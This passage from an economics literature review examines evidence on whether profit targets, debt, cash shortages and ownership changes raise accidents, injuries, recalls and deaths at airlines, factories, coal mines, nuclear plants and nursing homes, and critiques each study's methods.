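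The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Workplace violations concern hazards to employees, such as unsafe loading equipment, and an airline can neglect those while maintaining its aircraft properly. The method also assumes that fuel prices and interest rates affect accidents only through whatever the violations measure. The reviews covered only 80 months, so an effect of employee stress could easily have gone undetected. Even the basic result for fuel prices is fragile, because it was significant only with a three-month delay. Fuel prices also rise for all airlines at the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

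### Profit targets

Peter Madsen's 2013 study suggests that researchers were wrong to look for a linear relationship between airlines' profitability and their accidents. Madsen followed 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents, and compared each airline's profitability with a target based on its recent past. BYU News reported that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its target. For every 10% that its performance was above or below the target, an accident was 7% less likely.

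The behavioural theory in the previous section predicts roughly this for airlines below their targets. An airline just above its target also has a reason to limit spending, because spending more might take it below the target. Madsen did not think managers consciously traded safety for profit, but pointed to research showing that people take risks to reach a goal without realising it.

A peak in accidents at middling profit margins could also explain why earlier studies disagreed. Suppose accidents are most likely at a margin of 5%. A researcher who studies mostly airlines that earn more than 5% will find that more profitable airlines are safer. If most of the airlines earn less than 5%, the researcher will find the opposite, and with an even mixture may find no link.

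The result held when Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents, although incident data have the reporting problem that Rose described. Oster and colleagues raised the more serious objection that Madsen did not identify how safety suffered near the target or check whether the extra accidents were the kind that cost-cutting would cause. Some of the accidents were as minor as a baggage cart hitting a parked plane. Oster and colleagues add that fixed schedules, labour agreements and regulations govern much of airlines' maintenance and training, so managers may have little room to cut them in a bad quarter.

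Madsen's finding also implies that airlines in the deepest financial trouble are safer than those that narrowly miss their targets. Theories in which owners near bankruptcy gamble with safety predict the opposite. Regulators watch struggling airlines more closely, which might explain some of the difference, but Madsen's data can't show whether it does.

### A reversed sign in newer data

Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez (2024), in *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents*, followed 94 American airlines by quarter from 1991 to 2018. In a plain Poisson model, airlines with higher profit margins had more accidents in the following quarter. The coefficient on profit margin was +0.970, almost exactly Rose's figure with the opposite sign. The standard error was 0.315, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

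The researchers distrusted this result because so few quarters had any accidents. The average was about 0.1 per airline. They therefore used a zero-inflated model, which assumes that there are two kinds of quarter. With probability *F*, the airline is in a state in which it has no accidents at all. Otherwise, the number of accidents varies around an average *λ*, and may still be zero. This gives

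expected accidents = (1 − *F*) × *λ*

A higher margin raised both *F* and *λ*, so more profitable airlines were more likely to be in the accident-free state but had more accidents when they were not. Pérez-Granja and colleagues take this to mean that profitable airlines are less likely to have an accident, but more likely to have further ones after the first. The second claim goes too far, because *λ* is an average over all quarters in which an accident was possible, including those without one, and does not describe what happens after a first accident.

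The overall effect of profit depends on *F*. With the published estimates, the two effects cancel out when *F* is about 25%. Above that level, more profit means fewer expected accidents, and below it, more profit means more of them. *F* falls as an airline flies more, so higher profit may be associated with fewer accidents at airlines that fly little and more accidents at busy ones. This would resemble the pattern in Rose's incident data.

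There are two reasons to be cautious about the whole analysis. First, the highest profit margin in the data is 50 times costs, which no airline earns by flying passengers. A few such errors or oddities can distort an estimate. Second, the plain model implies that doubling an airline's flights increases its accidents by only about 25%. Rose's assumption that accidents rise in proportion to flights seems more natural. If the newer model adjusts too little for the number of flights, busy and profitable periods will look more dangerous than they are.

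Pérez-Granja and colleagues found no link between profit and incidents. Accidents at more profitable airlines caused fewer deaths, but this result is based on only 11 airlines. The researchers also sorted airlines into four groups by profit margin. Their model predicted the most accidents in the middle two groups, at about 0.2 per quarter, compared with 0.05 in the least profitable group and 0.08 in the most profitable. This resembles the peak that Madsen found, but the figures aren't adjusted for the number of flights, so the middle groups may have more accidents simply because they contain bigger airlines.

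To support their reversed sign, they cite one international study, in which Pedram Fardnia and colleagues (2020) examined 110 airlines in 26 countries. But they give two opposite accounts of Noronha and Singal's findings in their literature review, so their description of this study may also be unreliable.

The difference between small and large airlines has held up best of all these results. It appears in two kinds of data in Rose's study and again in data that run to 2002, and it may help explain the reversal after 1991. The average effect across all airlines is much less certain. Rose's estimate may have been right for its time but may not apply to the industry now, which has fewer fatal accidents and different airlines.

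### Lost bags and late flights

Airlines lose bags and run late far more often than they crash, so the effect of financial distress on service is easier to measure than its effect on safety. Phillips and Sertsios studied 21 American airlines from 1997 to 2008. They used share prices and debts to estimate each airline's probability of defaulting in the next quarter, and compared distressed airlines with healthy ones and with those already in Chapter 11 bankruptcy.

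| Estimated for an average airline | Mishandled bags per 1,000 passengers | Average delay of late flights |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of default | 5.8 | 52 minutes |
| 60% risk of default | 7.7 | 65 minutes |
| In Chapter 11 | 5.3 | 43 minutes |

Airlines' service got worse in financial distress and recovered in bankruptcy, as the theory about running down a reputation predicts. Airlines in distress also charged about 28% less, after allowing for changes in demand. Phillips and Sertsios argue that a shortage of cash alone can't explain the lower prices, because an airline doesn't need cash to cut its prices. A more plausible explanation is that managers were trying to bring in revenue quickly and worrying less about the future.

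Bad service may itself drive an airline towards bankruptcy. To separate this from the effect of financial distress on service, Phillips and Sertsios used the share of an airline's assets that creditors could recover in a liquidation. Airlines with a larger share can borrow more, which raises their risk of default, but the share should not directly affect how many bags go missing. The results depend heavily on this assumption; without it, the estimated effects of distress on service were smaller and no longer statistically significant. The findings on bankruptcy come from only nine bankruptcies. In the analysis of punctuality on individual routes, the effect of distress was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for all of an airline's routes sharing the same finances.

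The study left out accidents because they are so rare, and cited earlier research in which airlines with better service also had better safety records. Still, managers may treat baggage and safety very differently. An airline can understaff its baggage desk without breaking any rules, but the FAA sets minimum standards for maintenance and crews.

### Deregulation

When the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, critics feared that competition would reduce profits and lead airlines to skimp on safety. According to Rose's survey, the accident rate of large airlines was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before.

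Accident rates were already falling before 1978, and Rose found that they roughly followed the same trend afterward, apart from a slight rise above it between 1987 and 1990. Profits could still affect safety. Rose estimated that a 7.6-point fall in operating margin would raise the accident rate by about 7%, which would be hard to see amid normal year-to-year variation. But competition did not undo decades of progress, which had been the more alarming fear. Raghavan and Rhoades later reported that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978, but their count includes minor accidents. Oster and colleagues found that fatal accident rates at large scheduled jet airlines had fallen so far that flying was, by many measures, the safest form of commercial transport.

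The causes of accidents didn't suggest widespread neglect either. If airlines had cut back on maintenance, equipment failures should have caused a growing share of accidents. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn found that accidents from equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, more than accidents as a whole. A study of 42 jet engines at seven airlines found that they went longer between visits to the repair shop after deregulation, but were no more likely to shut down. At least for those engines, it seems airlines could do less maintenance without making flying more dangerous.

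New airlines had a less reassuring record. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins calculated that between 1979 and 1986, a passenger's chance of dying on a given domestic flight was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones. But the new airlines carried few passengers, and the whole difference came from three fatal crashes, each at a different new airline. Most studies of all accidents, rather than only fatal ones, found new airlines no worse than established ones, and Evans found that new airlines had about half as many accidents per flight. Inexperience may also have mattered more than money. Rose found that airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents, and in Oster and Zorn's data, pilot error caused almost four times as many accidents per flight at new airlines as at the old major ones.

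Commuter airlines provide some evidence that safety investment can reduce accidents. In 1978 the FAA raised its requirements for their pilots, crew training and maintenance, and for the first time specified the minimum equipment for a flight. Their passenger fatality rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the improvement came from fewer accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and bad weather, the kinds of accidents the new rules were meant to prevent. The rules don't explain all of the improvement, because commuter airlines were also replacing piston-engined aircraft with safer turboprops.

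## Do debt and cash shortages raise injuries and product failures in other industries?

In most studies of other industries, firms with more debt or less cash cause more harm, usually by a few per cent. The best evidence concerns workplace injuries, which are common enough for researchers to detect small changes. Cohn and Wardlaw linked an annual injury survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to the accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces. Their data cover 25,380 factories, shops, depots and other sites between 2002 and 2009. The average site had 353 employees and about four injuries a year for every 100 of them. Just under a third of the injuries kept someone off work for at least a day.

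### Debt and injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw compared each site with itself over time and controlled for anything that affected its whole industry or state in a given year. When the parent company's debt was higher by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), the site's injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. For a site with 353 employees and the average injury rate, that would mean 15.4 injuries a year instead of 14.6. The range within two standard errors is about 0.4% to 10.7%, so the true effect could be nearly twice as large or almost zero.

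Injuries that caused workers to miss at least a day of work increased by 6.5%. In industries that rely heavily on buildings and machinery, all injuries increased by 7.7%. Even the 5.6% increase is larger than earlier estimates of the effect of a trade union, or of a government inspection that ends in a fine.

The timing suggests that injuries were not causing firms to take on debt. A firm's debt one and two years earlier helped predict its injuries, but its debt in later years did not. However, Cohn and Wardlaw don't regard this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries, because something else may have changed at the same firms.

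### Fewer violations at indebted firms

An older study of American factories suggests the opposite. In *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2003, Golbe and Filer analysed 5,492 safety inspections at 793 plants between 1972 and 1987. The inspectors enforced the rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Golbe and Filer counted serious violations, those that put workers in immediate danger, and about 70% of the inspections found none.

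More profitable firms had fewer serious violations, about 3.5% fewer for each extra percentage point of operating margin, which agrees with Rose's results for airlines. But firms with more debt also had fewer violations. At firms with margins between zero and 10%, an extra 10 percentage points of debt was associated with about 5% fewer violations. The difference was larger at firms losing money, and too small to distinguish from chance at the most profitable firms.

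Golbe and Filer offer several explanations. Lenders may watch indebted firms closely, or managers may take more care because an expensive accident could bankrupt them. The second explanation fits the pattern well, since debt mattered most at the weakest firms. Debt may also change the kind of safety a firm buys, because lenders can check machine guards more easily than training. OSHA's safety rules mostly concern machinery and procedures, so a firm that bought guards and cut training could have fewer violations without being any safer. Cohn and Wardlaw similarly suggest that firms save on safety in ways that break no rules. If so, both studies' findings could be correct, because they measured different things.

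The result for debt is also statistically fragile. When Golbe and Filer ignored lasting differences between plants, plants with more indebted owners had more violations. The relationship reversed only after they used random effects, which allow for such differences but assume they are unrelated to the owner's debt. They explain the reversal by suggesting that plants prone to violations tend to have more indebted owners, which contradicts that assumption. Cohn and Wardlaw used fixed effects, which don't require the assumption. Golbe and Filer also found that inspections of indebted firms were more likely to end in a penalty, which is hard to reconcile with better compliance.

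Results from studies of single industries are also mixed. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, Beard found in 1992 that trucking companies with higher share valuations had fewer violations at roadside inspections. Golbe had earlier found that American railways in financial difficulty during the 1960s had weaker safety records. But in a 1989 study of nuclear power plants, Jonathan Feinstein measured financial strength by bond ratings and found no sign that economic incentives affected safety.

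### Sudden gains and losses of cash

Cohn and Wardlaw found a less consistent link between injuries and cash flow than between injuries and debt. In a simple comparison, workplaces whose owners had more cash flow had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when they added fixed effects, as did the link for cash holdings. One possible reason is that busy factories earn more money but also have more injuries, which could hide any safety benefit from the extra money. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore turned to three natural experiments.

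The first was the 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, during which American companies brought home $312 billion. Cohn and Wardlaw compared injuries in 2002–03 and 2005–06 at 949 workplaces whose owners had foreign profits and at 949 matched workplaces. Before the holiday, injury rates in the two groups followed almost the same trend.

The second was the credit crisis. From August 2007, American firms struggled to replace loans that were falling due. Firms that happened to have large debts due in 2008 had to find the cash elsewhere, while those with longer loans could wait. Cohn and Wardlaw counted a firm's workplaces as affected if the firm had to repay debt worth at least 3% of its assets within a year.

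The third was the rise in the oil price from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, and its fall to the $40s in 2009. Oil producers could spend the extra income on their other businesses. Cohn and Wardlaw studied 150 workplaces that belonged to oil producers but did not extract oil themselves.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Change in owner's cash, as a share of assets | Change in injuries relative to the comparison group |
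|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | 949 | About 4% more | 2.4% fewer |
| Credit crisis | 575 | About 4.5% less | 2.8% more |
| Doubling of the oil price | 150 | About 4% more | 2.2% fewer |

Cohn and Wardlaw scaled these results up to a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, or 14.6% of assets. They estimated separately for each of the three events that this much extra cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.7%, 11.9% and 8.4%. The 11.9% figure, for the credit crisis, matches a variant in which they paired workplaces from the same industry, not their main estimate, which implies about 9.3%. All three figures also depend on guesses about how much cash the firms gained or lost. For the tax holiday, for example, Cohn and Wardlaw assumed that firms could spend all their recent foreign profits at home.

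Each experiment has weaknesses. The credit crisis experiment is the least convincing, because 59% of the affected workplaces were in consumer industries, compared with 21% of the comparison group, and injuries in the two groups had been following different trends. Cohn and Wardlaw repeated the comparison twelve times, matching the workplaces on a different characteristic each time. Injuries rose more at the affected workplaces all twelve times, and the difference was statistically significant in eleven. But they did not detect an effect of the crisis on injuries that kept people off work for at least a day. The oil result comes from only 19 companies and could have another cause, since a chemical plant that slows production when oil is expensive may have fewer injuries because it is producing less.

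The three experiments are more persuasive together than any one is alone, because they affected largely different firms and any other explanation would have to account for the same pattern in all three.

The tax holiday also helps distinguish between theories. Injuries fell by about 4% at a firm with debts worth a quarter of its assets, but did not fall at a firm with no debt. This fits the theory that indebted firms could not raise money for worthwhile safety measures. Under debt overhang, the owners would have preferred to keep the windfall rather than spend it on safety.

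### State taxes

Changes in state corporate taxes provide another test. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) examines 13 tax increases and 20 tax cuts between 2002 and 2011. After an increase, injuries rose by 6% relative to those at workplaces in states that did not change their taxes. The rise was 9.4% in a comparison of neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. Tax cuts had no detectable effect.

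A cash shortage probably can't explain all of this. The average increase was 0.8 percentage points, so a plant worth $100 million that earned $10 million a year would pay another $80,000, or 0.08% of its assets. That is about a fiftieth of the changes in Cohn and Wardlaw's experiments, yet the effect on injuries was more than twice as large. Injuries also rose relative to workplaces the same company owned in other states. A company can move cash between its plants, so a general shortage should affect all of them. Managers may instead have been trying to protect each plant's reported profit.

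Tax cuts did not reduce injuries, which also counts somewhat against the financing constraint theory. Managers might cut safety quickly when costs rise but not restore it when costs fall. Or the tax cuts may have been too small to relieve firms that were short of cash.

### Does cutting safety pay?

Cohn and Wardlaw also compared firms' injury rates with their market value the following year. When a firm's injury rate was one standard deviation higher, its value was lower by 6.1% of its book assets. They call this a 6.1% fall in firm value, but the average firm in their data was worth about 1.7 times its book assets, so the fall is closer to 4% of market value.

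They estimate that each injury costs a firm about $99,000. Part of that is probably higher wages, since workers expect extra pay for dangerous jobs. The rest could come from insurance, stoppages and lower productivity. At a site with 353 employees, 5.6% more injuries would cost about $81,000 a year. An owner that caused those injuries by cutting $50,000 from the annual safety budget would lose money overall. It might still make the cut if it needed $50,000 immediately and could not borrow it.

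This calculation would help explain why firms with plenty of cash don't make the same cuts. But nobody knows how much the firms in the data saved, so the savings may have been worth more than the injuries cost. Bad management could both raise injuries and lower a firm's value. The estimate also leaves out any workers' losses that firms didn't pay for through wages or insurance.

### Product recalls

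Financial pressure may also make products more dangerous. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To test whether finances were the cause, they used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. They also found that firms with more debt due at the start of the credit crisis later had more recalls, which resembles Cohn and Wardlaw's result for injuries. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, a later study of China and the United States, attributes Kini and colleagues' findings to indebted firms investing too little.

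A recall happens only if someone discovers a fault and decides to act on it. According to the American Marketing Association's *The Boeing Lesson* (2024), laws meant to prevent frivolous lawsuits also make recalls less likely, which suggests that managers have some choice about whether to recall a product. Firms short of money have a reason to avoid expensive recalls, and if many did, recall figures would understate how much debt affects product safety. Recalls can also involve goods made years earlier, so a rise in recalls during a crisis does not necessarily mean that quality fell at that time.

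### Deaths in Chinese coal mines

Nie and Zhao (2015), in *Financial Leverage and Employee Death*, studied Chinese coal mining, a much more dangerous industry in which accidents killed an average of 4,643 people a year between 2000 and 2011. They matched official accident notices from 2001 to 2006 with mining companies' accounts, for a sample of 22,076 firm-years.

Using a Poisson model like Rose's, they found that an extra 10 percentage points of debt relative to assets was associated with about 4.3% more deaths. Nie and Zhao's earlier draft, *Leverage and Employee Death*, reported a 3% increase using a somewhat larger sample. Adding fixed effects for each company raised the estimate to about 12%, but doing so excluded about 90% of the data, including every company without a death.

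Deaths are harder to hide than minor injuries, but the data still miss most of them. The data include 2,814 deaths over six years, about a tenth of what the national average would imply. The company accounts leave out the smallest firms, and Nie and Zhao acknowledge that some mines may conceal accidents. Their result was also only marginally significant when they used deaths per thousand employees instead of the number of deaths.

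Deaths cost mine owners too little to have caused heavy borrowing. Before 2005, a company paid at most about $10,000 in compensation and $18,750 in fines for each death. At the typical death rate, these payments came to less than 1% of gross profit. Owners therefore had little financial reason to prevent accidents, even when they had money.

Political connections are a more serious rival explanation, because they might help a mine both obtain loans and evade safety rules. *The mortality cost of political connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2013) found that the worker death rate at politically connected Chinese companies was five times that at unconnected ones. Nie and Zhao reply that connected companies should be unusually profitable, but indebted mines were not. This is only indirect evidence, because they had no measure of each company's connections.

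The link between debt and deaths was clear among mines with low or moderate debt, but not among the most indebted quarter, whose debts exceeded 74% of their assets. If risk-shifting were the cause, the link should be strongest in that quarter. A shortage of cash for equipment is a more plausible explanation. Nie and Zhao had no figures for safety spending, so they tried to test this explanation using investment per employee in productive equipment and buildings. Companies with more debt invested less, and those that invested less had more deaths.

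Nie and Zhao's study is one of the few outside aviation that try to measure the steps between debt and harm, but its evidence for those steps is weak. Much mining equipment is for extracting coal rather than protecting miners, and mechanised mines may have fewer deaths simply because fewer people work underground. The link between debt and deaths also hardly changed once Nie and Zhao controlled for investment, though it should have weakened if lower investment explained why indebted mines had more deaths. When coal prices were higher, mines invested more but also had more deaths, perhaps because they dug faster.

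## Do owners, lenders and profit targets affect safety at solvent firms?

Workers probably suffer more injuries when managers are struggling to meet a profit forecast, even at firms with plenty of money. Pressure from lenders seems to have a similar effect, though the evidence is weaker. The effect of more profit-minded owners on safety is mixed, with fewer injuries at some companies and more deaths at nursing homes.

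### Profit forecasts

A listed company's share price can fall sharply when its profits fall short of stock market analysts' forecasts. eBay's fell 22% after the company missed a forecast by one cent a share, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). For a company with 100 million shares, one cent a share is only $1 million, which managers could save by postponing some maintenance.

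Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched OSHA's injury records for 2002–11 with the accounts of 868 companies. They focused on companies that met their earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because earlier research had shown that these companies more often take special steps to raise their reported profit. Their injury rates were about 12% higher than those of companies that missed the forecast or beat it by more. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives a range of 5% to 15% after allowing for other differences. The median was 4.2 injuries per 100 employees at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with 3.7 at the others.

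Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts did not have the most injuries, as they should have if a rush of orders had both pushed companies past their forecasts and caused the extra injuries. The comparison group also included companies that narrowly missed their forecasts, whose managers were probably under the same pressure, so the true effect may be larger than 12%.

Caskey and Ozel examined two possible causes, heavier workloads and lower spending. They measured workload by production per employee. At the companies that just met their forecasts, 10% more production per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries, relative to the other companies. This relationship is weak, so heavier workloads probably explain only part of the difference in injuries.

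The researchers had no figures for safety spending, so they estimated how far each company's discretionary spending per employee fell below its normal level. They found more injuries at companies where it fell further. Because this spending includes advertising and office salaries as well as training and supervision, the result is only indirect evidence that companies cut safety to meet forecasts. The injury records are also annual, so they can't show whether injuries rose just before a company reported its profits.

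Other research makes the explanation more plausible. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* found that injuries rose more after state tax increases at companies that barely met their profit forecasts, and at companies that used temporary workers, who cost more to train. UCLA Anderson Review describes similar results from other studies. In one, injury rates were 10% higher at companies under attack from short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. In another, companies released 15% more toxic substances when they just met their forecasts.

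These findings resemble Madsen's result that airlines had the most accidents when their profits were close to a target. A lack of money does not easily explain them, because a company that beats its forecast by two cents may have no trouble paying its bills.

### Lenders who gain control

A company can break a loan covenant while it can still pay its debts. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) reports that about 40% of indebted companies break a covenant at some point, mostly without going bankrupt. The lender can then use the threat of demanding early repayment to raise the interest rate, reduce the company's credit or press it to cut costs.

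Covenants also allow a kind of natural experiment, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. Suppose two companies have loans that require a net worth of at least $50 million, and one has $51 million while the other has $49 million. Their finances are almost identical, but only the second has breached its covenant and so given its lender extra power. If the second company then becomes less safe, the lender's power is a likely cause.

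Chatterjee and colleagues studied 2,049 American companies between 2000 and 2017. In the year after breaching a loan covenant, a company had 22% more violations of health and safety rules. Companies averaged only 0.31 violations a year, so this amounts to one extra violation per company every 14 years. Among companies within 20% of the covenant's threshold, the increase was 25%. The researchers also report an 83% increase in penalties, but their estimate, interpreted in the usual way, implies a rise of only about 15%.

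The paper calls these violations accidents, but an inspector can find a violation where nobody has been hurt. Workers who fear for their jobs may also complain to OSHA more often, which would lead to more inspections. Complaints can't be the whole explanation, because injury rates also rose in OSHA's survey of larger workplaces in dangerous industries.

A bigger problem is that the companies on either side of the threshold were not very alike. Even within 20% of it, companies in breach averaged 0.38 violations and the others 0.16, a gap almost three times the estimated effect. Adjusting for size, profitability and other characteristics removes most of the gap, but these adjustments would hardly matter if the two groups were as similar as the companies in the example. The adjustments may also miss other differences.

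It is also unclear whether the lenders' demands or a shortage of money caused the rise in violations. Violations rose at companies with above-average debt but not at the others, which suggests a shortage of money. Chatterjee and colleagues also found a clear rise only at companies without a credit rating, but the estimates for companies with and without one are too close to tell apart. Another possible cause is overwork. They cite research in which companies cut their workforce by 10% in the year after a breach, leaving more work for the remaining employees.

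Golbe and Filer had suggested that indebted factories had fewer violations because lenders watched them closely. If so, violations should fall when lenders gain more power, but here they rose.

### Buyouts and stock market listings

Private equity firms raise money from investors, buy companies largely with debt and try to sell them at a profit some years later. Such a purchase, or buyout, gives the company a demanding owner and usually adds to its debt. But it also frees a listed company from pressure to meet analysts' quarterly forecasts.

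Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell after buyouts of listed American companies. They followed 395 workplaces from four years before a buyout to four years after, and compared each with up to five workplaces of similar size in the same industry. They used separate inspection records to study violations. The ranges below come from different versions of the analysis.

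| Measure | Level before the buyout | Change relative to comparison workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries per 100 employees | 6.7 | 11–15% lower |
| Injuries per 100 employees that led to lost or restricted work | 3.4 | 7–13% lower |
| Share of inspections that found a violation | 60% | 9–12% lower |
| Share of inspections that found a serious violation | 33% | 22–29% lower |

Inspectors who arrived without notice found fewer violations. New owners might have discouraged workers from reporting injuries, but that would not explain the inspectors' findings. The companies cut employment by about 13%, but mostly at workplaces that already had few injuries, so they did not simply get rid of dangerous jobs.

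The fall in injuries began only in the second year after a buyout, which fits a gradual change in working practices. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information and monitored operations more closely. One former private equity executive said they sometimes planned for profits to fall for the first two years because the investments would pay off later. Injuries also fell more at companies that, before the buyout, had many analysts following them or many shareholders who traded often. This supports the idea that no longer having to meet analysts' forecasts helped, but such companies may differ in other ways, and Cohn and colleagues call any conclusion about short-term pressure speculative.

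The study found no change in injuries after buyouts of companies that were already private. Those companies had no analysts' forecasts to meet, so this result also fits the explanation that buyouts reduce injuries by removing that pressure, but the sample had only 108 workplaces. Private equity firms may also have picked companies whose safety was easy to improve.

Injuries fell less after buyouts that added more debt, although the estimate is imprecise. This agrees with Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier finding that injuries rise with debt, and suggests that better management reduced injuries by more than the extra borrowing increased them.

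Studies disagree on whether companies are safer off the stock market. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones. The raw averages were 7.9 injuries per 100 employees at listed companies and 8.4 at private ones. One explanation is that newspapers and regulators watch listed companies more closely. Consistent with this, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones when local newspapers closed. But *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) found worse safety under listed owners in American coal mining.

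Analysts, too, can improve or harm safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight is weak and few workers belong to unions. Managers of those companies were also more likely to discuss safety when presenting results. Analysts' questions may therefore make a company safer in most years, while their forecasts make it more dangerous in years when profits are only just enough to meet them.

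### Nuclear plants with new owners

From the late 1990s, American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and about half of the country's nuclear reactors passed to independent power producers. The previous owners were utilities, whose prices regulators set according to their costs. The new owners had to sell at market prices, so they kept more of any money they saved. Some politicians feared that they would neglect safety.

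*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation and found that safety improved after the sales. Workers received less radiation, and the reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer of the unplanned changes in power that signal a malfunction. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Over the same period, the reactors also raised their output by about 10 percentage points, which should have created more opportunities for things to go wrong.

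Hausman attributes the improvement to the cost of shutdowns. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour. Each day of shutdown costs the owner $960,000 in revenue, most of which would have been profit because a running reactor is cheap to operate. A malfunction that closes the reactor for a month could therefore cost far more than the maintenance that would have prevented it. The old system, which based prices on costs, may have weakened this incentive.

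In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai disputed the size of the improvement. After correcting what they considered errors of method and data, they found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. It was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or when they used only the years before 2008. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). Neither side found that the new owners made the reactors more dangerous.

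None of these is a direct measure of catastrophic risk. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a very large one. That is plausible for failures that begin with poor maintenance, but an owner could prevent most costly shutdowns and still neglect a safeguard that would matter only in an extreme accident.

### Nursing homes

The worst results came from American nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,674 homes that private equity firms bought between 2000 and 2017, along with other for-profit homes. It covered 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and measured deaths during the stay or in the following 90 days.

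In a simple before-and-after comparison, deaths at nursing homes rose only 2% after a buyout, relative to other homes. But the new owners began to admit healthier patients, which would hide a decline in care. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, so Gupta and colleagues used distance to compare, in effect, similar patients who ended up in different homes because of where they lived. On this comparison, going to a home owned by private equity raised the chance of death by 11%. About 15 in 100 patients died within the period, so the increase is one or two more deaths per 100 patients.

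The method matters because of the gap between 2% and 11%. It works only if distance affects survival solely through the choice of home. Gupta and colleagues found that distance was unrelated to the health risks they could observe, but patients who live near these homes may differ in unobserved ways. The 2024 journal version also gives 11%. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated 10%, or 20,150 deaths over twelve years.

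The changes in care make the higher death rate more believable. After buyouts, nursing assistants, who help patients move about and reduce infections by keeping them clean, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, who do more of the medical work, and seemed to maintain the quality of care for their sickest patients. The extra deaths were mainly among lower-risk patients. Patients also became less mobile and reported more pain. This is some of the clearest evidence that financial pressure can reduce care and that reduced care can harm patients, although a 3% cut in hours seems small beside an 11% rise in deaths.

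Debt may also have contributed. Interest payments rose by more than 200% after buyouts, and quality fell mainly at homes with larger financial liabilities. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the owners' demand for profit from that of the debt they added.

Studies of nursing homes disagree. Gupta and colleagues mention research on five chains in Ohio that found little decline in quality, though it did not examine deaths. During the COVID-19 pandemic, homes owned by private equity did at least as well as others.

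### Who pays when safety fails?

Factories, reactors and nursing homes differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show why the results differ. Comparisons within each industry offer better clues.

Owners seem to take more care when failures cost them money. Caskey and Ozel found that the link between profit forecasts and injuries was weaker in states where injuries add more to the cost of workers' compensation insurance. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, reports that companies that just met their forecasts had 4.8% fewer injuries in those states. The link was also weaker at companies that depended on government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. Strong unions, which can refuse unsafe workloads, were associated with 6.4% fewer injuries.

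Nursing homes have less to lose from poor safety than nuclear plants do, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut, whereas a nursing home can collect more by keeping a patient longer. Gupta and colleagues found that homes extended the stays of lower-risk patients after buyouts. Government programmes provide 75% of the average home's revenue, and quality fell mainly at homes that depended more on Medicare.

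Customers can punish poor quality only if they notice it and can go elsewhere. Many nursing home patients are ill or confused, and their families respond little to the government's published ratings, which fell after buyouts. Competition may still help. Gupta and colleagues describe a study in which private equity owners increased nurse staffing where homes faced many competitors and reduced it where they faced few. Cohn and colleagues cite research showing that health inspection results improved after buyouts of restaurants, whose customers can easily eat elsewhere.

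Workers and neighbours often have less choice than diners, so their safety depends more on regulators. A nuclear regulator can close a plant, so a fault can be expensive even before it causes an accident. OSHA's fines are a much smaller threat. The companies in the covenant study paid an average of $5,591 a year in penalties and had an average market value of about $1 billion.

Hausman warns that the nuclear result might not hold if regulation became less strict, because limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. It might also not hold at a plant about to close, whose owner would have little future income to protect by paying for repairs.

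## How have cost cuts led to accidents and compliance failures?

Investigators of four well-documented disasters found that the firms had neglected safety for years, despite warnings from their own staff. Only one of the firms, a small seaplane airline, was clearly short of money. The other three were profitable. Unlike most of the statistical studies, case histories like these can show which work a firm left undone and how that led to harm.

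### Chalk's Ocean Airways

On 19 December 2005 a Chalk's seaplane took off from Miami for the Bahamas. About a minute later its right wing broke off, and all 20 people on board died. Chalk's had three passenger seaplanes of a 1940s design. Creditors had forced the airline into bankruptcy in 1999. In 2002, under a new owner, it lost $244,000 on revenue of $5.4 million, according to a news article reposted on an aviation forum as *South FL news Chalks*. If three aircraft each brought in an equal share of that revenue, grounding one for seven weeks would have reduced revenue by about the amount of that year's loss.

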